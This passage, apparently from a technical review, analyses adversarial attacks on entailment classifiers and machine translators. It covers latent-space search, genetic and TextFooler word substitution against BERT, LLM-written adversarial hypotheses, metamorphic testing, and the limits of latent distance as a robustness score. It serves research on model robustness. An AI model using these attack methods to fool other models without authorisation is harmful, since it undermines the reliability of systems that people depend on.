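The new hypothesis is vaguer because it replaces "man" with "person" and "his dog" with "a dog". The instructions to SNLI's workers suggested a similar change, from dogs to animals, as a way to write a true caption. If many workers followed that example, a classifier could have learned to treat general words as a sign of entailment. Bowman and colleagues found similar shortcuts in their own simple classifier, which learned to associate "playing" in the premise with "outside" in an entailed hypothesis. Two more queries, each changing only one of the two expressions, would help test this explanation for the LSTM, but Zhao and colleagues do not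 report any.

The embedding classifier averages the vectors of the words in each sentence, so it ignores their order. Its prediction changes to entailment when the hypothesis becomes "The man is walking by the dog". TreeLSTM, which follows the grammatical structure of a sentence, changes its prediction only when the hypothesis becomes "A man is winning a race", and it changes to neutral. Four of the six words in that hypothesis differ from the original, compared with two for the LSTM. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more accurate classifiers take larger changes to fool. The average latent distances follow the same order as accuracy, at 0.12 for the embedding classifier, 0.14 for the LSTM and 0.26 for TreeLSTM.

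Two of these classifiers are weak targets. The embedding classifier labels 62.0% of test pairs correctly and the LSTM 69.6%, while TreeLSTM reaches 89.0%. Two years earlier, Bowman and colleagues reached 75.3% by simply adding up word vectors and 77.6% with an LSTM. Errors are easy to find in a classifier with 69.6% accuracy, since five random test pairs have an 84% chance of including at least one that it mislabels. The search can contribute by finding an error close to a pair that the classifier labelled correctly.

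### Which of the new pairs are errors

Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge the grammar of the new hypotheses and their similarity to the originals, but do not report asking anyone to label the new pairs, which validity requires. Readers can label the six pairs printed in the paper themselves, since SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene usually settles the label. For example, the second premise, "The man walks among the large trees", appears with the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods", which is neutral.

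| Classifier | New hypothesis | Change of answer, as printed | Likely correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grilling man* | | | |
| Embedding | The man is walking by the dog. | contradiction → entailment | contradiction, perhaps neutral |
| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | contradiction → entailment | contradiction |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | contradiction → neutral | contradiction |
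| *Man among trees* | | | |
| Embedding | The man is lost at the woods. | contradiction → neutral | neutral |
| LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | neutral → contradiction | neutral |
| TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | neutral → contradiction | contradiction |

Three of the six are clear errors. Both "entailment" answers for the grilling man are wrong, because the pair is neutral at most, even supposing that a man at a grill could walk past a dog or that "the person" is somebody else in the photograph. The LSTM's answer about the crying man is also wrong, because people can cry while they walk among trees. That example is perhaps the best of the six, since only one word changes and the sentence stays natural.

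TreeLSTM's label of neutral for "A man is winning a race" is probably an error too, though a milder one. Under the same-scene convention, he is the man at the grill, so the pair is a contradiction. Someone who took "a man" to be a different man would also choose neutral.

In the first row for the man among trees, Zhao and colleagues give the pair's true label as neutral, yet the embedding classifier's answer changes from contradiction to neutral. If the row is printed correctly, the classifier was wrong about the original pair and right about the new one, since "lost at the woods" means the same as before despite the bad grammar. The search would then have corrected a mistake, as it could with the photographs of churches and towers. But the row may be a misprint, because the other two changes for this premise run from neutral to contradiction, and Zhao and colleagues say that all the classifiers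 predict the original label correctly in their entailment examples. With the arrow reversed, the row would show a fourth clear classification error.

In the last row, TreeLSTM is right to change its answer from neutral to contradiction. The correct label has changed too, because a man in a bed is not walking among large trees.

Both of the doubtful TreeLSTM examples change the meaning a lot. This is a risk with any strong classifier, because the search has to go further before the classifier's answer changes, and a longer step is more likely to change the correct label too. Six printed pairs are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

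### Replacing one word at a time

Most attacks on text since then have changed individual words and kept the rest of the sentence. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma et al., 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and recombination. The algorithm begins with 60 copies of the hypothesis, each with one word replaced. To choose a replacement, it takes up to eight near neighbours of the word from a set of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together, keeps the four to which a language model assigns the highest probability in that position, and picks the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. In each generation, candidates with a high probability of the wrong label are more likely to become parents. A new candidate takes each of its words from one of two parents and then receives one more replacement.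 The attack fails if it does not succeed within 20 generations or would have to change more than a quarter of the words.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a classifier with 83% accuracy, starting from 500 sentence pairs that it labelled correctly. The attack had to change the classifier's answer from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. It succeeded for 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words on average, or about two words of a nine-word hypothesis. In one premise, a runner in purple "strives for the finish line", and the hypothesis is "A runner wants to head for the finish line". Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changes the answer from entailment to contradiction, although the new hypothesis follows from the premise just as well.

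The attack starts from pairs the classifier labels correctly, so it does not count corrected mistakes as successes. But it needs the classifier's probabilities, while the latent search needs only its labels. The 25% limit on changed words would also have ruled out every TreeLSTM and LSTM example for the grilling man, since even "The person is walking a dog" changes a third of the words. Alzantot and colleagues had volunteers label adversarial film reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. They did not run this check for entailment, so the 70% success rate depends on the assumption that synonyms preserve the label.

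Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a faster attack called TextFooler. It first ranks the words by how much the classifier relies on them. If F_Y(X) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label Y for the text X, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

with an extra term if deleting the word changes the label. The attack then replaces words in order of importance. It considers up to 50 synonyms with the same part of speech and discards those that make the whole sentence too different according to a separate neural network. If any remaining synonym changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it picks the one that lowers the correct label's probability most and goes on to the next word.

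TextFooler lowered the accuracy of BERT, a large pretrained language model fine-tuned on SNLI, from 89.4% to 4.0%. It changed 18.5% of the words and used an average of 60 queries per pair, compared with an estimated 2,600 or so for the latent search against TreeLSTM. Much of this drop in accuracy depended on the ranking, since accuracy fell only to 59.2% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions.

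Jin and colleagues also report that TextFooler had a success rate of 95.8% against InferSent, another SNLI classifier, compared with 70.0% for Alzantot and colleagues' attack. Alzantot and colleagues had published the same success rate, and the same share of words changed, for their own classifier. Jin and colleagues probably copied both numbers instead of running the older attack on InferSent. The two attacks also had different goals, because TextFooler may cause any wrong answer. TextFooler may well be stronger, but this comparison does not measure by how much.

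Jin and colleagues had people relabel 100 adversarial entailment pairs generated against BERT, and the new labels agreed with those for the original pairs 85% of the time. Even if all the disagreements were invalid examples, the attack would still cause valid errors on about 81% of the pairs that BERT had labelled correctly. The true share may be higher, since people also disagree about unaltered SNLI pairs.

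Some adversarial examples are invalid because replacing a word can change whether one sentence entails another. Jin and colleagues note that "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", although the same replacement would be harmless in a film review. The similarity check gives little protection on sentences this short. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack only from 4.0% to 3.6% and the average similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. Some replacements also produce bad grammar, as in "The boys are in band garment".

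Much of TextFooler's success seems to come from its access to the classifier's probabilities. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares eight attacks on BERT that, like the latent search, use only the classifier's labels. With a limit of 100 queries per pair, these attacks succeed on 22.1% to 25.8% of SNLI pairs. The comparison with TextFooler is rough because the experiments may differ in other limits.

### Language models that write the hypothesis

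Latent-space GANs did not become a standard way to attack text because, according to Jin and colleagues, GANs for text were hard to work with and meaning shifted in the latent space. Newer methods get fluent sentences from pretrained language models. Many word-replacement attacks now use a masked language model, which learns to fill gaps in sentences, to propose words that fit the context. This improves the grammar but does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Both "child" and "dog" fit in "The ___ is at the beach", but replacing one with the other can change whether the premise entails the sentence.

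Controlled generation changes the whole sentence while holding some property fixed. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues note in *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) that Iyyer and colleagues introduced attacks in 2018 that rephrase a sentence with a different syntax. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning and therefore the label, so it avoids changes such as a kid becoming a girl. But it cannot produce most of the hypotheses that would test an entailment classifier, such as the man crying in the woods.

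In *VAULT* (2025), the large language model Llama 4 Scout writes new candidate hypotheses for a premise from scratch, and three other language models check their labels. The attack targets RoBERTa-base, an improved version of BERT with 125 million parameters. Training this classifier further on the resulting pairs raised its accuracy on the SNLI test set from 88.48% to as much as 92.13%. Training it on additional ordinary data instead brought accuracy to 89.42%, and training it on paraphrases lowered accuracy to 84.73%, so the extra quantity of data does not explain the whole gain.

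Kazoom and colleagues describe a similar procedure. The language model receives a premise, the intended label for the new pair, and similar SNLI pairs, with equal numbers for each label. It writes several hypotheses. The procedure keeps a hypothesis only if the classifier mislabels the pair and all three judge models give it the intended label. It then groups these errors by similarity, so that mistakes about negation might form one group and mistakes about numbers another. A small network learns which groups are most useful for retraining, based on how the classifier's accuracy changes afterwards.

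With this selection, RoBERTa-base reached 92.60% on SNLI. That is only about half a point above the best result in *VAULT*, so most of the improvement seems to come from generating and checking the pairs. Accuracy also rose from 75.04% to 80.95% on ANLI, a dataset of pairs that people wrote to fool classifiers. The gain on ANLI is better evidence that the retraining corrects real weaknesses, because those pairs did not come from a language model.

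Like Song and colleagues' attack on images, this procedure starts from a label rather than an existing hypothesis, so it produces unrestricted adversarial examples. But Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to check the labels, while Kazoom and colleagues rely on language models and need no human annotation.

Keeping only the pairs that all three language-model judges label as intended should remove many bad labels, but it also means the method can expose only weaknesses that the judges do not share. If all three make the same mistake as the classifier, the procedure discards the pair as badly labelled. It also discards pairs on which the judges disagree, some of which may be hard but valid. The approach is therefore well suited to improving a small classifier with the help of larger models, but testing the judges themselves would still require people to label the pairs.

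Language models can also generate pairs whose correct label is meant to change. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 1,500 SNLI test hypotheses, 500 from each class. The model rewrote each one twice, once for each of the other labels, with as little rewording as possible, which gave 3,000 pairs. A manual review confirmed the intended labels. A classifier fails this test if it keeps its old answer when the correct one has changed. Attacks that look only for changed answers cannot detect this error. TreeLSTM would have passed the test on "The man is lost in a bed" because its answer changed along with the correct label.

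## Finding faults in machine translation

A classifier returns one of a few labels, so an attacker can detect a changed answer by comparing two labels. Translations are harder to compare because, as Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Seq2Sick*, the possible output sentences are almost infinite. A natural adversarial example must do more than change the translation, since nearly any new sentence would do that. For example, "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" should have different translations.

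Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the comparison of labels with a probing function P, a yes-or-no test on a translation. They reuse the sentence generator and inverter from their entailment attack. For an English sentence s and a translator T, the search looks for

s′ = G(z*), where z* is the z closest to I(s) for which P(G(z), T(G(z))) = yes

Here G stands for the whole path from latent vectors to sentences, and I for the whole path back. The search needs only the translations, so it can be run on a commercial service. Zhao and colleagues ran it on Google Translate, from English to German, using the system as it was on 15 October 2017.

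### Introducing the word "stehen"

A simpler probe checks whether the translation contains "stehen", the German for "to stand". One search starts from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", which Google translated with "sitzen" (to sit), and ends at "A man and woman stand on the bench", which became "Ein Mann und eine Frau stehen auf der Bank". This translation is correct, since the English also changed from sitting to standing. The same happens when "People sitting on the floor" becomes "People standing on the field", and when Asian women sitting in a "Restraunt" become Asian kids standing in one, a sentence in which Google also corrected the spelling to "Restaurant".

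Zhao and colleagues concede that these examples reveal no weakness in the translator, and suggest using them to help people learn a language. The probe is at fault because it checks only the German, and whether "stehen" is a mistranslation depends on the English. A stricter probe would also require that the English sentence contain no word for standing. Someone would still have to check the results, because German often uses "stehen" where English uses "be". For example, "The glasses are on the table" is "Die Gläser stehen auf dem Tisch".

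### Dropped verbs

The other probe tests whether the English sentence contains two particular verbs while the German translation contains only one of them. A missing verb is an error whatever the original sentence said, so the search can change the meaning. Zhao and colleagues give four examples.

| New English sentence | Google's translation | Literal meaning of the German |
|---|---|---|
| People sitting in a living room eating. | Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen. | People who are sitting in a living-room meal |
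| A man walking down a street playing. | Ein Mann, der eine Straße entlang spielt. | A man who is playing along a street |
| A man is laughing walking down the ground. | Ein Mann lacht auf dem Boden. | A man laughs on the floor |
| She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit. | She is cooking for a wedding |

In the living-room example, Google turned the verb into part of a noun. German joins nouns into compounds, and "essen" (to eat) is also, with a capital letter, the noun for a meal. Google attached it to "Wohnzimmer" (living room), so the translation has people sitting in a "Wohnzimmeressen", a living-room meal. A correct translation would be "Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmer sitzen und essen". A probe that searched for the letters "essen" anywhere in the German would find them in "Wohnzimmeressen" and miss the error, so the probe has to recognise whole words. Zhao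 and colleagues do not describe how theirs works.

This search started from a sentence that Google had already mistranslated. "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" became "Leute, die in einem dim Restaurant essen sitzen", which leaves "dim" in English and runs the two verbs together ungrammatically. A probing function can find only the kind of error its designer had in mind, and this one misses these faults because both verbs are present.

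The wedding sentence is perhaps the most worrying of the four because its German translation is fluent. The translation describes a woman catering a wedding instead of a woman in wedding clothes, and a reader who saw only the German would have no reason to doubt it.

All four translations are wrong, but the English is not always natural. Few people would write "A man is laughing walking down the ground", so a bad translation of it is unsurprising. The living-room and wedding sentences are better evidence of faults in the translator, though a comma before "eating" or "dressed" would make them easier to follow. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether adding one restores the missing verb in the translation.

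Zhao and colleagues conclude that a word acting as a gerund, roughly an -ing form, "often gets dropped from the translation". Their examples suggest such a pattern, although "dressed" is not an -ing form. The examples cannot show that this happens often, because the search is designed to return failures and they do not report how many searches they ran or how many sentences with two verbs Google translated correctly. Estimating a rate would require translating a random sample of such sentences and counting the errors.

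It is too late to do this for the 2017 system. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) announced that Google Translate now uses Gemini, Google's large language model, for text in nearly 20 languages, including German, starting in the United States and India. Yao promises better handling of idioms and slang but gives no figures on missing words.

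### Keeping the meaning of the source

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose a different criterion. An attack on a translator should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. They start from a source sentence x and a reference translation y, written by a person. The attack changes x to x̂, and the model's translation changes from y_M to ŷ_M. With a similarity score s between 0 and 1, the relative damage to the translation is

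d = [s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)] / s(y, y_M)

or 0 if the score does not fall. The success of the attack is

S = s(x, x̂) + d

An attack succeeds if S is greater than 1, which means it damaged the translation more than the source. In one example, the altered French sentence has a similarity of 0.81 to the original and the translation loses 84% of its score, so S is 1.65.

Michel and colleagues compare the translation of the altered source with the original reference translation, so the alteration has to preserve the source's meaning. The reference serves the same purpose as the label that a norm-bounded attack copies from the original image. If the alteration changes "sitting" to "standing", the reference no longer matches the source, and a perfect translator would appear to fail.

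Their training experiments support this reasoning. A French-to-English model trained only on sentences altered without regard to meaning scored 53.4 on ordinary test sentences, down from 55.7. Training on sentences with swapped letters, which people can still understand, gave a score of 55.6. The changes that ignored meaning had probably taught the model to mistranslate.

Michel and colleagues mostly use chrF as the similarity score s. It measures how many short sequences of characters two sentences share. Its correlation with human ratings of similarity was 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English, higher than for two other common scores, though in English the difference from one of them was not significant. But chrF can miss a dropped word. In another of their examples, typos in a French sentence changed the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", and the measured damage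 was zero even though the month was lost.

Michel and colleagues compared three attacks that each alter up to three words. Against one French-to-English model, S was 0.98 for unrestricted replacements, 0.96 for replacements with similar word vectors and 1.09 for swapped letters. Only swapped letters consistently exceeded 1 across models and languages. But chrF gives typos an advantage, because swapping two letters leaves most of a sentence's characters in place. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and found that the similar-word attack did better for Czech and German sources under a score based on words and synonyms.

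Michel and colleagues also object that Zhao and colleagues sidestep whether the source keeps its meaning. This is a fair criticism of the "stehen" probe, but not of the probe for dropped verbs, which checks each translation against its own source and needs no reference translation. The wedding search began with "She is cooking food while wearing a dress", so the meaning of the source changed, but the new translation is still plainly wrong. A strict requirement to preserve meaning would discard this error. For attacks that introduce a keyword, they suggest changing the source score to check that the source lacks the keyword's English counterpart, which amounts to the stricter "stehen" probe.

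### Comparing translations of similar sentences

Metamorphic testing needs neither a reference translation nor a particular error to look for. It checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are related in the way they should be. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) credits Pesu and colleagues with first applying the idea to translation. A later version is structure-invariant testing, which He, Meister and Su (2019) introduced in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*. It assumes that sentences which differ by one word should have translations with similar grammar, and works as follows:

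1. Replace one noun or adjective in a sentence with another that fits the context, using the language model BERT, and repeat this to get a set of variants.
2. Translate the original and all the variants.
3. Parse each translation to find its grammatical relations, such as subject and object.
4. Count each type of relation, and add up the differences between the original's counts and each variant's.
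5. Report the variants whose total difference exceeds a threshold, starting with the largest.

For example, Google correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. When "tall" replaced "smart", the translation meant "I live on campus, I am tall". The change in grammar between the two translations exposes the error without anyone supplying the right translation.

He and colleagues tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator on 200 sentences from CNN articles, translated from English to Chinese, and checked the reports by hand. For Google, 64 of about 92 reports contained a real error in the translation of either the original sentence or the top-ranked variant. For Bing, 70 of 100 did. Many of these errors were already present in the original sentence's translation. Checking the three top-ranked variants in each report revealed another 79 errors for Google and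 66 for Bing that were absent from the originals' translations.

Missing words were common. Among the top-ranked results, He and colleagues counted 35 sentences with this fault for Google and 17 for Bing. One translation of "lying to Congress" left out "to Congress", the part that made the lying a crime. He and colleagues also describe a German zoo website that offers children up to 15 free entry on their birthday. Google's English version left out "on their birthday", and the zoo refused free entry to a 14-year-old. So the omissions that Zhao and colleagues found were not confined to odd sentences from a generator, though this does not confirm that translation systems have particular trouble with gerunds. He and colleagues noticed that some of the reported errors had been fixed after they released their data in July 2019.

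About 30% of the reports were false alarms, since a good translator may rearrange a sentence when a word changes. The method also misses errors that occur in every variant. If Google dropped "dressed" from the wedding sentence whatever the other words were, all the translations would have the same structure and the method would not report the error.

Researchers have since applied metamorphic tests to large language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2, using 36 relations between inputs and outputs. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and up to 80% for individual relations. The tests cover many language tasks, so these rates don't measure how often translation fails. According to the article, the ambiguity of language also makes false alarms hard to avoid.

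### Attacks on newer translators

Swapping letters, the most successful attack in the 2019 comparison, harms newer systems much less. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped two adjacent letters in a growing share of words and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that measures translation quality. They then estimated how many COMET points a model would lose if every word had a swap.

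| English to German | COMET without typos | Estimated loss with a swap in every word |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS, a small model for one language pair | 84.6 | 73.6 |
| NLLB, a translator for 202 languages | 87.8 | 22.5 |
| Tower, a language model trained to translate | 88.2 | 19.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | 3.9 |

The models differ by less than 4 points on clean text but by almost 70 in their sensitivity to typos. Size alone does not explain the difference in sensitivity, because two multilingual models of about the same size responded very differently. Peters and Martins chose the swaps at random, but an attacker could look for the most damaging ones.

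Two studies from 2026 do search for text that is hard to translate, to build harder tests for translation systems that do well on the existing ones. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. The network's gradient shows which replacements should make the text harder to translate. In the stronger of the paper's two methods, one phase of replacements lowers the predicted quality and a second makes the result more fluent. "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" first becomes nonsense about a "bone sensitive shopping duo", then "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

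The altered text clearly no longer means what the original did. As with the probe for dropped verbs, the test is still valid, because Kalikman and colleagues compare each translation with the altered text. Across 200 texts, five target languages and three translators, the average xCOMET score, an automatic rating from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Asking a language model to replace two words lowered it only to 0.86. The score fell by 0.13 for NLLB and 0.11 for Gemini-3-Flash, so the much stronger translator was only slightly less affected.

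The human ratings are less impressive. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of NLLB's translations fell from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. The grammar of the English fell from 4.0 to 2.4 and its plausibility from 4.4 to 2.8, so the attack damaged the English more than the translation. People did not rate Gemini's translations, so the evidence against Gemini rests on automatic scores, which may be unreliable on strange text.

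Some of NLLB's errors resemble Google's in 2017. After Kalikman and colleagues' method changed a few words in one text, NLLB's Spanish translation left out a whole sentence that it had translated correctly before the change. In another text, NLLB's German translation left out the word "run" from the phrase "run interests of our athletes". This is less clearly a fault, because the phrase makes little sense and a human translator might also leave the word out.

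Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, train a language model to do the rewriting. It writes several versions of each text, and training makes the versions with the highest rewards more likely. The main part of the reward for rewriting x as y is

r = 5 · (Q(x) − Q(y)), limited to the range from −2 to 2

where Q estimates translation quality. Other parts reward good grammar, similar length and a similar meaning. The reward for meaning is the same for any rewrite above a fixed similarity threshold, because an earlier version that kept rising with similarity encouraged the model to change almost nothing.

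On texts from WMT25, a translation benchmark, the average COMET score fell from 0.63 to 0.48. The same language model without this training left it at 0.64. On the previous year's texts, which were not used in training, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54. These scores are for translations into Italian by NLLB and another older translator, the two systems that supplied the training signal.

Zogaj and colleagues then had ten German speakers rate NLLB's German translations of 50 texts on a scale from 1 to 100. With the rewritten texts, translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3, while the naturalness of the English fell from 67.1 to 60.0 and its grammar from 69.8 to 67.1. This is stronger evidence than Kalikman and colleagues' ratings, because the scores fell more for the translations than for the English. But the raters did not judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. In one example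 from the paper, an attempt to "flog poshness to the little people" becomes a "shot at slumming it with the common folk", which changes selling luxury into pretending to be poor.

Longer training lowered the automatic scores further but made the texts too repetitive to use. By step 3,500, the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in the generated texts, whereas the most frequent pair in the original texts, "go to", appeared 29 times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used the model from step 2,000. They suggest that the overused phrases may point to constructions that machine translators handle badly, but they do not test this.

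## Latent distance as a measure of robustness

For each adversarial example it finds against a classifier, the latent search also returns a distance, Δz. Zhao and colleagues average Δz over many inputs to score the classifier. They reason that a better classifier should require a larger change to fool, and that latent distance reflects a change in meaning better than pixel differences or counts of edited characters do. The search never uses true labels, so an engineer could compare classifiers on unlabelled data.

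### Ranking classifiers without labels

Zhao and colleagues computed the average over 100 MNIST test digits, ten of each, and over 1,260 test sentences for entailment.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average Δz | Share of inputs on which its Δz was the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digits* | | | |
| Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| *Entailment* | | | |
| Embedding | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
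| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

In both tasks, ranking the classifiers by Δz gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report p < 0.0005 on a sign test, which counts how often one classifier's distance exceeds another's on the same input. This is easy to believe for the digits, because a split as uneven as 78 to 22 would occur less than once in ten million trials if the forest and LeNet were equally likely to have the larger distance. The evidence for the LSTM's lead over the embedding classifier is weaker. The LSTM had the largest distance on about 227 sentences, against 189, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 6% of the time.

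A sign test can show that the differences in Δz are real, but not that Δz follows accuracy, because two classifiers would fall in the right order by chance half the time, and three would one time in six. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained many more classifiers on MNIST. In one series, the networks had a single hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 neurons. As the layer grew, average Δz followed a similar trend to accuracy, and the adversarial examples for one handwritten 3 looked less and less like the original. Another series lowered dropout, the share of neurons switched off at random during training, from 0.9 to 0, with a similar result. They also plotted 80 classifiers that differed in layer sizes, regularisation and amount of training data. They call the correlation between accuracy and average Δz strong, but give no coefficient in the text.

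The 80 classifiers are the best evidence for the claim. But if their accuracies range widely, the correlation between Δz and accuracy can be strong even if Δz cannot distinguish a classifier with 98% accuracy from one with 99%. Engineers are more likely to face that kind of choice.

Avoiding labels also saves little work for digits. Labelling the 100 test digits by hand would take minutes and would estimate the forest's accuracy with a standard error of about 3 points and LeNet's with about 1. The search would need 20 million queries at the earlier estimate of 200,000 per digit, and there is no fixed way to convert its result into accuracy. The method looks more worthwhile for data that only an expert can label. Latent search is still used as a test, and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes a framework that searches the latent space of a variational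 autoencoder mainly to assess robustness.

### Distance to an error or to another class

If the classifier is perfect, the search ends at an example that really belongs to another class. Δz then measures how far apart the classes are in latent space rather than the classifier's resistance to attack.

Zhao and colleagues concede that some of their examples seem to belong to a different class. They reply that the score works because fooling the classifiers in these cases took much larger changes. This is reasonable as long as weak classifiers make errors well before the search reaches the next class. But if two classifiers are both right nearly all the way to the next class, their scores will be nearly the same, even if one makes many more errors elsewhere.

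A less accurate classifier can get a higher score. Suppose the latent vector is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the generator draws a 3 if the number is negative and a 5 if it is positive. A classifier that switches its answer at 0 makes no mistakes, and the average distance to its boundary is 0.80. Moving the boundary to 0.5 makes the classifier mislabel 19% of the images but raises the average distance to 0.90, because fewer images lie near the new boundary. With all ten digits, a classifier that always answers "7" is right about a tenth of the time and has an infinite Δz.

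Δz falls when a classifier makes scattered errors, because many inputs then have an error nearby. This is probably why Δz tracked accuracy among the 80 classifiers. Some of the correlation may also come from inputs that the classifier mislabelled before any perturbation. Zhao and colleagues do not say they excluded these inputs. Many of them probably lie near the decision boundary, where a short step is enough to correct the label, and this lowers the average Δz.

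### Units and settings

The distances for digits and sentences are not comparable, even as fractions of a typical latent vector's length, because the two generators arrange different kinds of data in different ways. If the latent numbers are independent with a standard deviation of 1, a typical vector has length √64 = 8 for digits and √100 = 10 for sentences. LeNet's average distance of 1.61 is then about 20% of the typical length, and TreeLSTM's 0.26 is 2.6%, but this roughly eightfold difference does not measure how much more robust LeNet is.

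Even for one dataset, the unit of latent distance is arbitrary. If every latent number is doubled and the generator halves its input first, the images are unchanged but every Δz doubles. Dividing by the typical length removes this effect, but a second GAN trained on the same digits from a different random start might still place the 5s closer to the 3s than the first one did. Zhao and colleagues do not report repeating the ranking with another GAN. The distance also depends on the inverter, because reconstruction error shifts the point where the search begins. Random sampling overestimates the distance by an amount that depends on the shape of the boundary.

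OpenAttack, an open-source toolkit, has its own version of the text search, and its settings would change the scores a great deal. It tries ten random steps in which each latent number moves by at most 0.05, and doubles that limit whenever none of them succeeds. With 100 latent numbers, the first ten steps are each about 0.29 long, which is longer than the average that Zhao and colleagues found for TreeLSTM. This search would therefore almost never give a Δz near 0.12 or 0.14. If one of the first ten steps usually succeeded, all three text classifiers might get nearly the same score. Δz values should therefore be compared only when they come from the same generator, inverter and search settings.

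### Why a short step is enough

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that latent distance has a limit that no classifier can beat. They take a latent vector z of d independent standard normal numbers, a generator g and any classifier f. They then ask for the shortest step r such that f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(g(z)). This is Δz with a perfect search and no inverter. The argument goes as follows:

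1. The generator turns each latent vector into an image and the classifier labels it, so together they divide latent space into regions, one for each label.
2. Let A be everything outside region i. Write its probability as Φ(aᵢ), where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal number is below a.
3. Extend A to include every vector within a distance η of it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the extended set has a probability of at least Φ(aᵢ + η). A flat boundary gives exactly this value, and no other shape gives less.
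4. The newly included vectors are in region i but within η of a different label. Their probability is at least Φ(aᵢ + η) − Φ(aᵢ).

Adding up all the regions gives

P(Δz ≤ η) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η) − Φ(aᵢ)]

With two equally common labels, aᵢ is 0, so at least 68% of generated images are within a latent distance of 1 from a point where the label changes, and at least 95% are within 2. With ten equally common labels, aᵢ is 1.28, so at least 63% are within 0.5 and at least 89% are within 1.

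None of these figures depends on d, because the component of z along any single direction has a standard normal distribution. So 95% of vectors lie within 2 of a flat boundary through the origin, whatever the value of d. Typical vectors get longer as d grows, so a step of 2 falls from 25% of the typical length in 64 dimensions to 2% in 10,000.

Irregular boundaries shorten the distances further. Fawzi and colleagues describe a classifier that divides latent space into unit cubes and labels them alternately, like a chessboard. In 100 dimensions, at least 99% of vectors are within 0.05 of a label boundary, compared with 4% for a single flat boundary through the origin.

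The theorem applies to people and to a perfect classifier, because it counts correct changes of label as well as mistakes. It proves that classes must lie close together in a Gaussian latent space. Calling this "vulnerability" is misleading when distance is measured in that space.

The same inequality also applies to errors alone. Suppose LeNet mislabels 1.29% of generated digits, the same as its error rate on test digits. If A is the set of latent vectors that lead to errors, at least half of all latent vectors must lie within 2.23 of one in A. For the random forest, with a 9.55% error rate, the distance is 1.31. Higher accuracy therefore allows errors to be farther away, but a sevenfold drop in errors raises the limit by less than 1. The actual distances may be much shorter if the errors are scattered. Measuring them would require true labels, which Δz was meant to make unnecessary.

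The theory also gives reason to doubt the averages in the table above. For ten equally common labels, the proof by Fawzi and colleagues implies that the average Δz is at most about 0.47 for any classifier, but Zhao and colleagues report 1.24 and 1.61. Random sampling overestimates the distance to a flat boundary about twofold, which would raise the limit only to about 0.95. The rest of the gap might come from narrow adversarial regions that the samples miss, latent numbers on a larger scale, or an inverter that maps test digits to unusual parts of latent space.

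### Latent steps and pixel changes

The limit on latent distance holds for any generator. To turn it into a limit on pixel changes, Fawzi and colleagues need the generator to be smooth, meaning that a latent step of length t changes the image by at most ω(t). In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt for a constant L, and multiplying every limit above by L gives the limit in pixels. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, about √d, more than 80% of images are within 2L of one with a different label. This is a small change if L is much less than √d.

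Fawzi and colleagues conclude from this that if small pixel changes really don't affect people's answers, no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can model natural images correctly. If one could, small changes would alter people's answers too.

They also measured robustness on generated images, using a DCGAN with 100 latent variables for house numbers (SVHN) and another for CIFAR-10. The table gives the size of change that is enough to produce an adversarial example for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average length of a latent vector or an image. The changed image must still be an output of the generator in the fourth column, but can be any image in the last.

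| Classifier | Error rate | Latent step | Pixel change, generated images | Pixel change, any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SVHN* | | | | |
| LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
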